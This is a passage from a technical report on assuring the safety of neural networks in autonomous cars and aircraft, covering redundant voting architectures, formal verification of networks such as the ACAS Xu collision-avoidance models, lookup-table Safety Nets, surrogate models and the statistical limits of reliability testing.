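BMW's team assumes independence only in this first, simplified analysis. Its fuller method identifies conditions that affect several parts of the car and includes them in a simulation. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Treating these effects as unrelated would make the car look safer than it is. In the simulation of a partly blocked lane, all three sensor channels depend on the blocking vehicle's angle, how far it sticks out and the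 speed of BMW's own car, so unfavourable combinations make several simulated sensors perform badly together.

Engineers first have to find these conditions, and they can miss some if they change only one condition at a time. In a worked example with invented data, 100 tests run that way did not reveal that the other vehicle's angle mattered. A set of 96 tests covering all 16 combinations of four conditions showed that it did, and that its effect depended on speed.

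The simulation can include only causes that somebody has thought of. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes some that are unrelated to weather. A software fault can freeze or delay images before the car combines them with other data. If the calibration is wrong, the car places objects in the wrong position even though every sensor appears to be working. According to the paper, independence holds reasonably well for an isolated problem such as sunlight blinding a camera, but these other faults can undermine the whole combination, so separate fault detection is needed.

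### Voting on a driving plan

Voting suits BMW's yes-or-no decision about braking, but it is awkward for choosing a path. If three channels each plan a complete path and a broken-down car blocks the lane, one might pass it on the left, another might pass on the right, and the third might stop behind it. All three plans may be safe, but none has a majority, and averaging the two paths around the obstacle would steer the vehicle into it.

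Channels that choose the same manoeuvre still produce slightly different numbers, so the voter has to treat plans as agreeing if they are close enough. If the tolerance is 50 centimetres and three plans put the car 0, 40 and 80 centimetres from the centre of the lane, the middle plan agrees with both of the others, but they do not agree with each other. Engineers can tighten the tolerance and get more deadlocks, or loosen it and risk counting a faulty plan as agreeing with the others.

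Using different software and sensors in each channel reduces shared mistakes, but it makes correct channels more likely to disagree. Giving every channel the same list of objects would make their plans more similar, but an error in that list would affect them all. Doer-and-checker designs, such as Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback, do not require matching plans, because a checker can accept a plan it would not have chosen itself.

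### Four designs for a driverless motorway car

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared voting with three alternatives. They modelled a Level 4 motorway system, which drives without human supervision inside its domain:

- **Triple redundancy:** three complete driving channels send their plans to two simple voters. If there is no majority, the car carries out an emergency stop that it has prepared in advance.
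- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback:** this is Hermann Kopetz's design, with one monitor checking both the normal driving system and the fallback. The car stops after any single failure.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback:** the driving system and the fallback each have their own checker. The car can keep driving if only the fallback layer has failed.
- **AD-EYE:** a monitor sets limits within which the main channel may drive, and a separate fallback takes over if the channel breaks them. Nothing checks the fallback's plan.

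The researchers assumed that every complex part fails once in 100,000 hours and every simple part, such as a voter, once in a million hours. In the basic version of the model, 12.5% of the complex parts' failure rate comes from common causes that can make several of them fail together. A failed part gives wrong output 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. The prepared emergency stop succeeds 85% of the time. For triple redundancy, the researchers also assumed that correct channels fail to agree once in 10,000, 100,000 or a million hours.

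| Design | Avoiding an unsafe state, up to 35,000 hours | Staying in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Best | Behind voting with rare or medium disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second, overtaking voting with rare disagreement over time | Low |
| AD-EYE | Middle | Middle |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Good at first, then declines | Among the best |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Worst | Worst |

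How well voting works depends on how often the channels disagree. At one disagreement in 10,000 hours, correct channels deadlock more often than channels fail, and each deadlock triggers an emergency stop with a 15% chance of going wrong. When disagreements are rare, voting keeps the car running longest, but the car then continues with fewer working channels, so two faulty channels may eventually agree on the same wrong plan, or a faulty channel may be the last one active.

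The layer-wise design has a similar weakness. It was the safest over the periods modelled, but when the researchers ran the model until every car had stopped or reached an unsafe state, AD-EYE had the highest share of safe endings, followed by the channel-wise design. These two designs rely heavily on the prepared emergency stop, so their results depend most on how often it works. The layer-wise design was the most sensitive to failed parts giving wrong output instead of going silent.

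Surprisingly, raising the share of common-cause failures made every design last longer on average and hardly changed the split between safe and unsafe endings. The designs lasted longer partly because the model keeps each part's total failure rate fixed, so one common-cause failure replaces several separate ones. With three complex parts, raising the common-cause share from 5% to 20% reduces failure events from about 2.9 to 2.6 per 100,000 hours.

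The model also leaves out repairs, so a part that fails stays broken. A complex part has about a 30% chance of failing at some point in 35,000 hours, so two unrelated failures can easily combine, even if they happen years apart. The calculation at the start of this section counted only failures in the same hour, where common causes matter much more. An American motorist drives just under 300 hours a year, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure, so driving 35,000 hours would take more than a century, and the car would presumably be repaired in that time.

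Drago and colleagues did not check their model against real vehicles, so they present the results as comparisons between designs. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto, which has promoted Kopetz's design, although that design did not perform best on every measure. The model is more useful for hardware and software faults than for perception errors because it leaves out temporary errors, such as a network missing a pedestrian in one frame and working normally in the next. It therefore cannot estimate how often three channels would miss the same person.

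## What can be proved about a network before it is used?

Monitors and second networks miss some errors, and tests cover only the inputs tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, which can contain infinitely many inputs.

An engineer first specifies a region of inputs and a property that the network's output must have for all of them. For a collision-avoidance network, the region might be every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and the property might be that the network never gives the all-clear. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property, or it may stop without an answer because it has run out of time or its calculations are too imprecise.

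### A proof for two units

Take a tiny network that measures how far two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, differ. Both readings lie between 0 and 1. The network has two ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

The engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate the range of each value in turn, from the inputs to the output. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5.

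The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as unrelated. In fact h₁ can reach 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then h₂ is 0. The verifier can recover this by splitting the problem into two cases:

1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is off. The output is then x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first unit is off. The output is then x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

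The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds everywhere in it.

Splitting every unit in this way soon becomes impossible for larger networks. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

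Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving large sets of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with trial values for all the units, lets some of them temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one by one. To limit the number of cases, it splits a unit into "on" and "off" only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units often tightened the limits enough to settle all the others. Marabou, a later verifier from many of the same researchers, also works by splitting cases.

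Other verifiers rely on bound propagation. Instead of a range of numbers, they carry a straight-line formula in terms of the inputs from layer to layer. If the number z entering a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, the unit's output h satisfies

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the tiny network, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the inputs cancel and y is at most 1, which proves the property without any splitting. In larger networks the formulas are usually looser, so verifiers combine them with branch and bound. They split the region or a unit, calculate new bounds for each part, set aside the parts they have proved, and split the rest again. The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues made it faster in *Clip-and-Verify*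 by using the linear formulas to shrink the region it still has to search.

Reachability analysis follows the set of possible values through the network as a geometric shape. In the tiny network, at least one of the two units is zero for every input, so the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form an L along the two axes. The simple range method replaces this L with a square, whose far corner produces the false maximum of 2. Exact shapes break into more and more pieces as they pass through the layers, so tools often enclose them in simpler shapes. Some tools can follow a controller over time, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance for several seconds.

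All of these methods trade precision against speed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison in which no existing tool for collision-avoidance networks both works on large networks and always reaches an answer.

### The collision-avoidance networks of 2017

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had worked out the best manoeuvre for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for a certified aircraft computer. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took in five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

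Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. The researchers wrote ten properties to rule out particular kinds of bad advice. The table shows six of them.

| Situation | Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
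| Much the same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network tested | 11 hours |

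The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the last row, Reluplex had found an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, the requirement was too strict. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away, which was acceptable. A counterexample can reveal a fault in the specification as well as in the network.

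The size of the region also greatly affected how long a proof took. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same if each number in the input changed by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

None of the ten properties shows that a drone will avoid a collision if it follows the network's advice. Avoiding a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to later work.

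### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, on computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 13 tools entered and that the main part had 3,373 checks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which two researchers had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, settling 92%.

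The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. The competition used the same ten properties in 186 checks, and three tools settled each check within the 116-second limit. One of them, PyRAT, finished each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on these networks and some others. In the last four rows, the property was that the network's label stays the same when the pixels change slightly.

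| Network | Parameters | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Life of an aircraft bearing | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

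The number of parameters (mostly weights) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 checks allowed only a single pixel to change. In those checks, most units stay on or off throughout the region, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. The transformers are tiny, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU units and had the most checks left open. The benchmarks for the transformers and the small photographs also leave out cases that a simpler method can prove, which makes the tools look somewhat worse than they are.

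A driving model with 10 billion parameters would be about 70 times as large as VGG16, more than 2,500 times as large as the networks for small photographs, and about 130,000 times as large as the transformers. Faster tools will narrow the gap, but a useful proof about such a model would also have to cover a much larger range of inputs than those made by altering a few pixels.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Some of the best networks of this kind classify small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, labelled 84% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that such changes would not alter the label for 66% of the photographs. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label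 well over 95% of these photographs correctly, so a manufacturer would give up a lot of everyday accuracy for the proof.

### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its networks contain hard-to-find counterexamples that the organisers know about. Even so, the organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. These figures include invalid counterexamples, which would mainly waste a company's time. A false proof is more serious because it could hide a dangerous error.

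The transformer results show how hard false proofs can be to detect. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner, although it did much worse than the winner on the small photographs. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The competition could not determine which, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

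Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of each step. A property that holds in exact arithmetic can therefore fail when the network runs if the output is very close to the limit.

In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verification tools to write out their proofs so that another program can check them. A certifier would then have to trust only the checking program, which could be much simpler than the verification tool.

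### A proof that the answer stays the same

The ACAS Xu properties were possible because engineers could describe the dangerous situations with five numbers. Nobody can describe all images of pedestrians in this way, so researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x that people have labelled, and show that the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε:

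max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε

A robustness proof can rule out real faults. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang) shows a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel changes. A robustness proof for that image would have excluded the error.

But a robust network can still be wrong. A network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Researchers can avoid this by starting only from images that the network labels correctly, but the proof then covers only images whose pixels each differ from those by at most a few brightness levels. Almost no new camera image will be that close to a test image, because a single step by a pedestrian changes many pixels by far more.

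The competition's object-detection task has the same limit, because the proofs do not cover an object that the detector missed in the first place. The network is a simplified detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the property to be proved is that at least one of its boxes still identifies the object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One set of networks in the competition recognises objects in a room, and the region contains the images a camera would take if it moved slightly. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

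Another approach is to connect the network to a second one that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so the verifier has to search only five dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. The property to be proved is that the first network's distance estimate stays close to the distance used to draw the picture, so it concerns the accuracy of the answer. The winning verifier found violations in 12 of 21 cases and proved the property in 8. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw. If it never draws a vehicle in fog, they don't apply to fog, and somebody still has to show that the generated pictures resemble the real road.

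### Counting units and explaining answers

Companies can also analyse a network without proving anything about it. Code coverage is useless for neural networks, so researchers have proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input switches on. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure. Its program altered inputs until several similar networks disagreed about them, while also trying to switch on new units. It found thousands of errors, some of which would have steered a car into a guard rail. The program detected these errors through the disagreements, so the result is not evidence that neuron coverage reveals errors.

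In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues reported that tests generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects and produced less natural-looking images. High coverage is not a good reason to trust a network, though low coverage may still be a useful hint that the test images leave something out.

Explanation methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. One of them, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a neutral input x′ to the real input x and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each feature i on the way:

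IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the tiny network with readings of 0.9 and 0.2, and zeros as the neutral input, the contributions are 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to the output, 0.7. For an image, the method gives a contribution for each pixel, and engineers usually display these contributions as a coloured map.

These maps can reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 people with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and only 3 did afterwards. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also found that explanations could expose a misleading background, but the explanations could not reliably identify wrongly labelled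 training images. Participants in that study failed to pick out defective models from the explanations and relied mainly on the models' answers.

Some explanation methods depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and some methods still produced nearly the same saliency map. An assessor who saw only that map could not have told that the network was useless.

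Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that common explanation methods are also sensitive to small changes in the input. They describe a stricter kind of explanation, a set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the network's answer even when the other features vary within a stated range. Finding such a set requires formal reasoning about the network, so, like other proofs, it is difficult for large networks. The explanation shows only why the network gave its answer, which may still be wrong.

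### Proofs as evidence in aviation

Aviation already accepts proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, lets companies replace some tests with proofs.

*IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help to meet some of the main learning-assurance objectives for neural networks, namely those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance". This is weaker than an accepted one, since the project did not recommend any particular method or tool.

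The project's example was the bearing network from the competition, which uses a series of sensor measurements to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers know enough about wear to specify some properties of a correct estimate. They can require it to stay within an expected range for given measurements, or to move in the right direction when the measurements change. They can also check that errors of 5% to 40% in a few of the measurements do not change the estimate too much. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 checks on these networks.

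This case is favourable because the networks are small and ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models with more inputs.

The draft industry standard ED-324 also deals with formal methods, according to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025). Engineers can already get the tools from an established supplier, MathWorks. Its *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to run the competition's winner from MathWorks engineering software, again using the collision-avoidance networks as the example.

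A company that uses a proof as evidence still has to justify its choice of input region and property. For ACAS Xu, it could check more than the ten selected properties, because the original table gives the right advice for every entry. Engineers can compare the network with the whole table and store the entries it gets wrong. No such table exists for camera images, so although a proof of robustness can support the claim that sensor noise will not change a pedestrian detector's output, the company needs other evidence that the detector finds pedestrians.

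## When can every input be checked in advance?

A surrogate model is a neural network that reproduces a table or calculation. That table or calculation completely specifies what the network should do, so a surrogate avoids the main difficulty with camera images. Engineers use one when the table is too large to store, or the calculation too slow to run, where they need the answers.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the best-studied example. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) reports that the original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of numbers, which the developers thinned out by a factor of 180 to get a 2-gigabyte table. The table scores each possible piece of advice in 120 million situations. In simulated encounters a network did better than the table, and the paper notes that it smoothed over artificial jumps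 between entries.

A network that does well on average can still give dangerous advice in a particular situation. A Safety Net deals with this by storing the network's mistakes.

### Building a Safety Net

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built two Safety Nets for *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026). They used simplified open-source systems from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which calls them notional. One system advises on turns and the other on climbing and descending. The system for turns has 40 tables, one for each combination of previous advice and time to the closest approach. Each table covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings of the other aircraft, or 53,792 grid points.

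The construction has four steps:

1. The developers train the networks on the whole table. They hold nothing back for testing, because the network will never have to deal with a grid point it has not seen. Memorising the data, which developers normally try to prevent, is exactly what they want here.
2. They run the finished networks on every grid point and compare the advice with the table.
3. They store each grid point where a network is wrong, together with the right advice, in a lookup table.
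4. In use, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and searches the lookup table first. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
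| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The complete system gives the right advice at every grid point no matter how poor the networks are, since a worse network only makes the lookup table longer. The DLR researchers use this to meet some of EASA's hardest objectives. For example, LM-04 requires companies to limit the loss of performance between development and operation, and that loss is zero at every grid point. Out-of-distribution inputs are also easy to detect. The vertical table ends at an altitude difference of 8,000 feet, so a range check can reject an input of 9,000 feet.

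### Would a plain table be smaller?

The Safety Net for the horizontal system is about 9 times smaller than the table it replaces. The DLR researchers report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude (860 times) because they compare their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB of memory that a table-based ACAS Xu needs. That figure is for a much larger system, in which both aircraft can fly at many different speeds. The simplified horizontal system fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and its own table would take about 41 MiB, with five four-byte scores for each grid point.

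The Safety Nets also drop the scores and reproduce only the final advice. An ordinary array can do that with one byte per grid point. It would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system, less than half the size of the corresponding Safety Nets, and 35 MiB for the vertical system, less than a sixth of the size. The array would give the right advice at every grid point, and because it contains no network, the company would not need learning assurance.

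The Safety Nets are larger because each stored mistake takes about 210 bytes in the horizontal system and 280 in the vertical one. The vertical network is wrong at 2.23% of the grid points, so its lookup table needs 0.0223 × 280, or 6.2, bytes per grid point, compared with one byte in the array. The DLR researchers estimate that a more compact format, with only 17 bytes per mistake, would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Engineers could also shrink the array to about 17 MiB, because each entry is one of nine possible pieces of advice and fits into half a byte.

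Networks might do better on the full collision-avoidance standards. The researchers estimate about 1.2 billion grid points per table for ACAS Xu, and 130 million for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft. At one byte per point, an array for 40 ACAS Xu tables would take 48 GB. If the networks were still right at 99.65% of the points, and each mistake took 21 bytes because of the two extra speeds, the stored mistakes would take about 3.5 GB, which is still more than the 512 MB of memory in one current flight management computer. The networks might also be less accurate on a more complicated table. The researchers say that a production system would be considerably larger than theirs and that their figures are not an estimate of its size.

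### Compressing the real tables without a network

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tried a conventional method on the real ACAS Xu tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. A binary decision diagram finds an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the input, and stores any repeated part of the decision tree only once. These tables are repetitive because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice. The method reduced each of five 944 MB tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any of the advice. On four small embedded computers, the largest diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to give an answer, while the networks took 72 to 514.

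For comparison, Boniol and colleagues put the networks at 0.5 MB per table, or at least 65 MB with a safety net. The 65 MB figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an earlier design with one input held constant.

They also compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks agreed with 92% to 99% of the entries that say "clear of conflict", but with only 57% to 70% of those that call for a turn. An average over all entries does not show this difference, because most situations need no manoeuvre. Part of the gap may exist because these networks learned from an early version of the table. Julian and colleagues had measured 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their own network.

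The diagrams, like the plain array and the DLR's Safety Nets, contain only the advice, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores. When the other aircraft's position is uncertain because of sensor error, ACAS Xu adds up the scores for several possible positions, weighted by how likely each one is. It also combines scores when there are several aircraft to avoid. If the advice is to turn left for one aircraft and right for another, the advice alone does not show which turn is less dangerous.

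Boniol and colleagues expect that adding scores would make their diagrams much larger. This is the best argument for using a network, which can reproduce scores as well as advice, but scores are also harder to learn. When the DLR researchers trained small networks on all the scores instead of just the best advice, the typical share of grid points they had to store rose at least tenfold.

An exact copy also reproduces any flaws in the original. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the 2017 ACAS Xu proofs against the tables themselves, and several did not hold. One property requires that a drone never be advised to turn strongly when the vertical separation is large, but two of the five tables violate it. Either the tables are flawed or the rule is too strict, and an exact copy would give the same advice in both cases.

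### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the horizontal Safety Net rounds each position to one. For example, it treats an aircraft 6,100 feet away at a bearing of 13 degrees as 7,000 feet away at 9 degrees. The Safety Net is certain to give the table's advice for the rounded position, but nobody has proved that this advice is right for the real one. The DLR researchers acknowledge that their system differs in this way from earlier implementations, which they say interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points.

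In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) recommend rounding a network's inputs if this is accurate enough for the task and leaves few enough inputs to check. They consider it acceptable for collision avoidance because using the nearest table entry had worked well in simulation. Rounding left their networks with 860,672 possible inputs, and they ran all of them in less than a second. A verifier took 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger network. Some verifiers also treat a computer's arithmetic as exact. Running every input avoids this problem if engineers use the same program and hardware as the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of them.

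An earlier design, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), covers the space between the grid points. It divides the possible situations into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, a verifier works out which advice the network could give anywhere inside it. If this includes any advice that the table does not give at any corner, the box goes into the safety net. The network can then use measurements without rounding them.

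This proof is stronger, but it also assumes that if the table gives "left" at one corner of a box and "right" at another, either answer is acceptable anywhere in the box. It takes far more computing than running the network once per grid point, so the researchers kept both aircraft at constant speeds and considered only cases with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. This gave 304,000 boxes. Letting the speeds vary would have given about 37 million.

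### An estimate that is never too low

For some calculations, engineers know enough about the answer to cover every input without a verifier. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes a network that never underestimates a quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance. The method requires the quantity to be monotonic, meaning it never falls when an input rises.

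A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 40.3 metres from 22. The developers train the network to give at least 40.3 metres at the lower speed. They also build it so that its output cannot fall as the speed rises, by using no negative weights and only unit functions that never decrease. For any speed x between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, the true distance f and the network's estimate g then satisfy

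f(x) ≤ f(b) ≤ g(a) ≤ g(x)

The estimate is therefore high enough everywhere between the two speeds, though developers only have to check it at one of them. But the method makes the network overestimate the distance by at least 7 metres at 20 metres per second. Narrower intervals reduce the overestimate, and the method uses them mainly where the quantity changes quickly. With more inputs, the intervals become boxes, and the number of boxes can grow so fast that the method only works for a moderate number of inputs.

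### Fatigue life of a wing

Other surrogates have too many continuous inputs to check every combination, so engineers have to allow for some error. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to replace much of the calculation that predicts how many flights a part of a wing can make before a detectable crack appears. The usual method simulates the airflow and the resulting stresses for each stage of a flight, which takes a lot of computing and several teams of engineers.

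In the new pipeline, one network estimates the stresses in flight from quantities such as speed, altitude and weight, while a simple formula covers taxiing. Two more networks estimate the damage, one from the large change in load between ground and air and the other from gusts and manoeuvres. The pipeline then adds the two together using a standard rule. If 1,000 flights use up 2% of a part's life through the change in load between ground and air and 0.5% through gusts and manoeuvres, the part's predicted life is 1,000 / 0.025, or 40,000 flights.

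The researchers used data on 38 places in the wing of a military aircraft flying seven kinds of mission. For each place, they tested the pipeline on a mission they had not used for training.

| Error in predicted life | All test cases | Lives of 1,000 to 1 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.37% | 3.99% |
| Median | 3.60% | 2.88% |
| Largest | 424.89% | 17.65% |

The largest errors were for parts that would last more than a million flights. These errors matter little because the aircraft will be retired long before then. For shorter lives, the researchers give a margin of ±13.5%, and the conventional result should fall within it about 95% of the time. For a prediction of 40,000 flights, the range is 34,600 to 45,400.

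Fatigue engineers already divide predicted lives by a "scatter factor" because apparently identical pieces of metal can crack at very different times. With a factor of 3, they would allow the part in the example about 13,300 flights. A 13.5% error is small compared with this margin, but it uses up some of the protection meant for other uncertainties. To keep the full margin, engineers could start from the lower limit of 34,600 flights and allow about 11,500.

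Even then, about one prediction in twenty would fall outside the ±13.5%, and some would be too optimistic. Ladrón and colleagues leave for future work ways to make the networks favour cautious predictions, such as penalising optimistic ones more heavily in training. All 38 places also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the pipeline would work for a new part or another aircraft. The researchers present the pipeline as a complement to the conventional method. Nobody needs the answer within seconds, so engineers can repeat the full calculation for any part with a short predicted life.

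### Which tasks have this form?

A surrogate needs a table or calculation that engineers already trust. To check every input, engineers also need a small number of measurements with known limits, and a good reason to accept the answers between the grid points. That reason could be a simulation showing that rounding does little harm, a proof for each box of inputs, or a quantity that only rises or only falls. Control tables, braking distances and some structural limits can meet these conditions. The cruising-height network that Collins Aerospace took to the FAA also replaced a known calculation, so engineers could compare its advice with the original as often as they liked.

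The number of grid points limits whether every input can be checked. With 40 values for each input, five inputs make about 100 million combinations, which a computer can check, but eight make more than 6 trillion. There are about 10⁶⁵⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

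## How much testing or service experience shows that a network is safe enough?

A neural network that processes camera images has too many possible inputs to check them all, so the company has to test a sample and estimate how often the network fails. The sample can come from test drives, simulation or vehicles already in service. In each case, the sample's size limits how low a failure rate the company can show.

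### The 3/n rule

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher rates. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a company needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours.

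Two papers from 1993 made this case for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. Ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

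Littlewood and Strigini still considered the billion-hour requirement reasonable. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults during a test improves reliability more and more slowly. In the test records of one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure kept rising as testers removed faults. But total test time rose faster, from 22 times that expected time after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a neural network, so a cautious tester restarts the count of failure-free hours from zero after either one.

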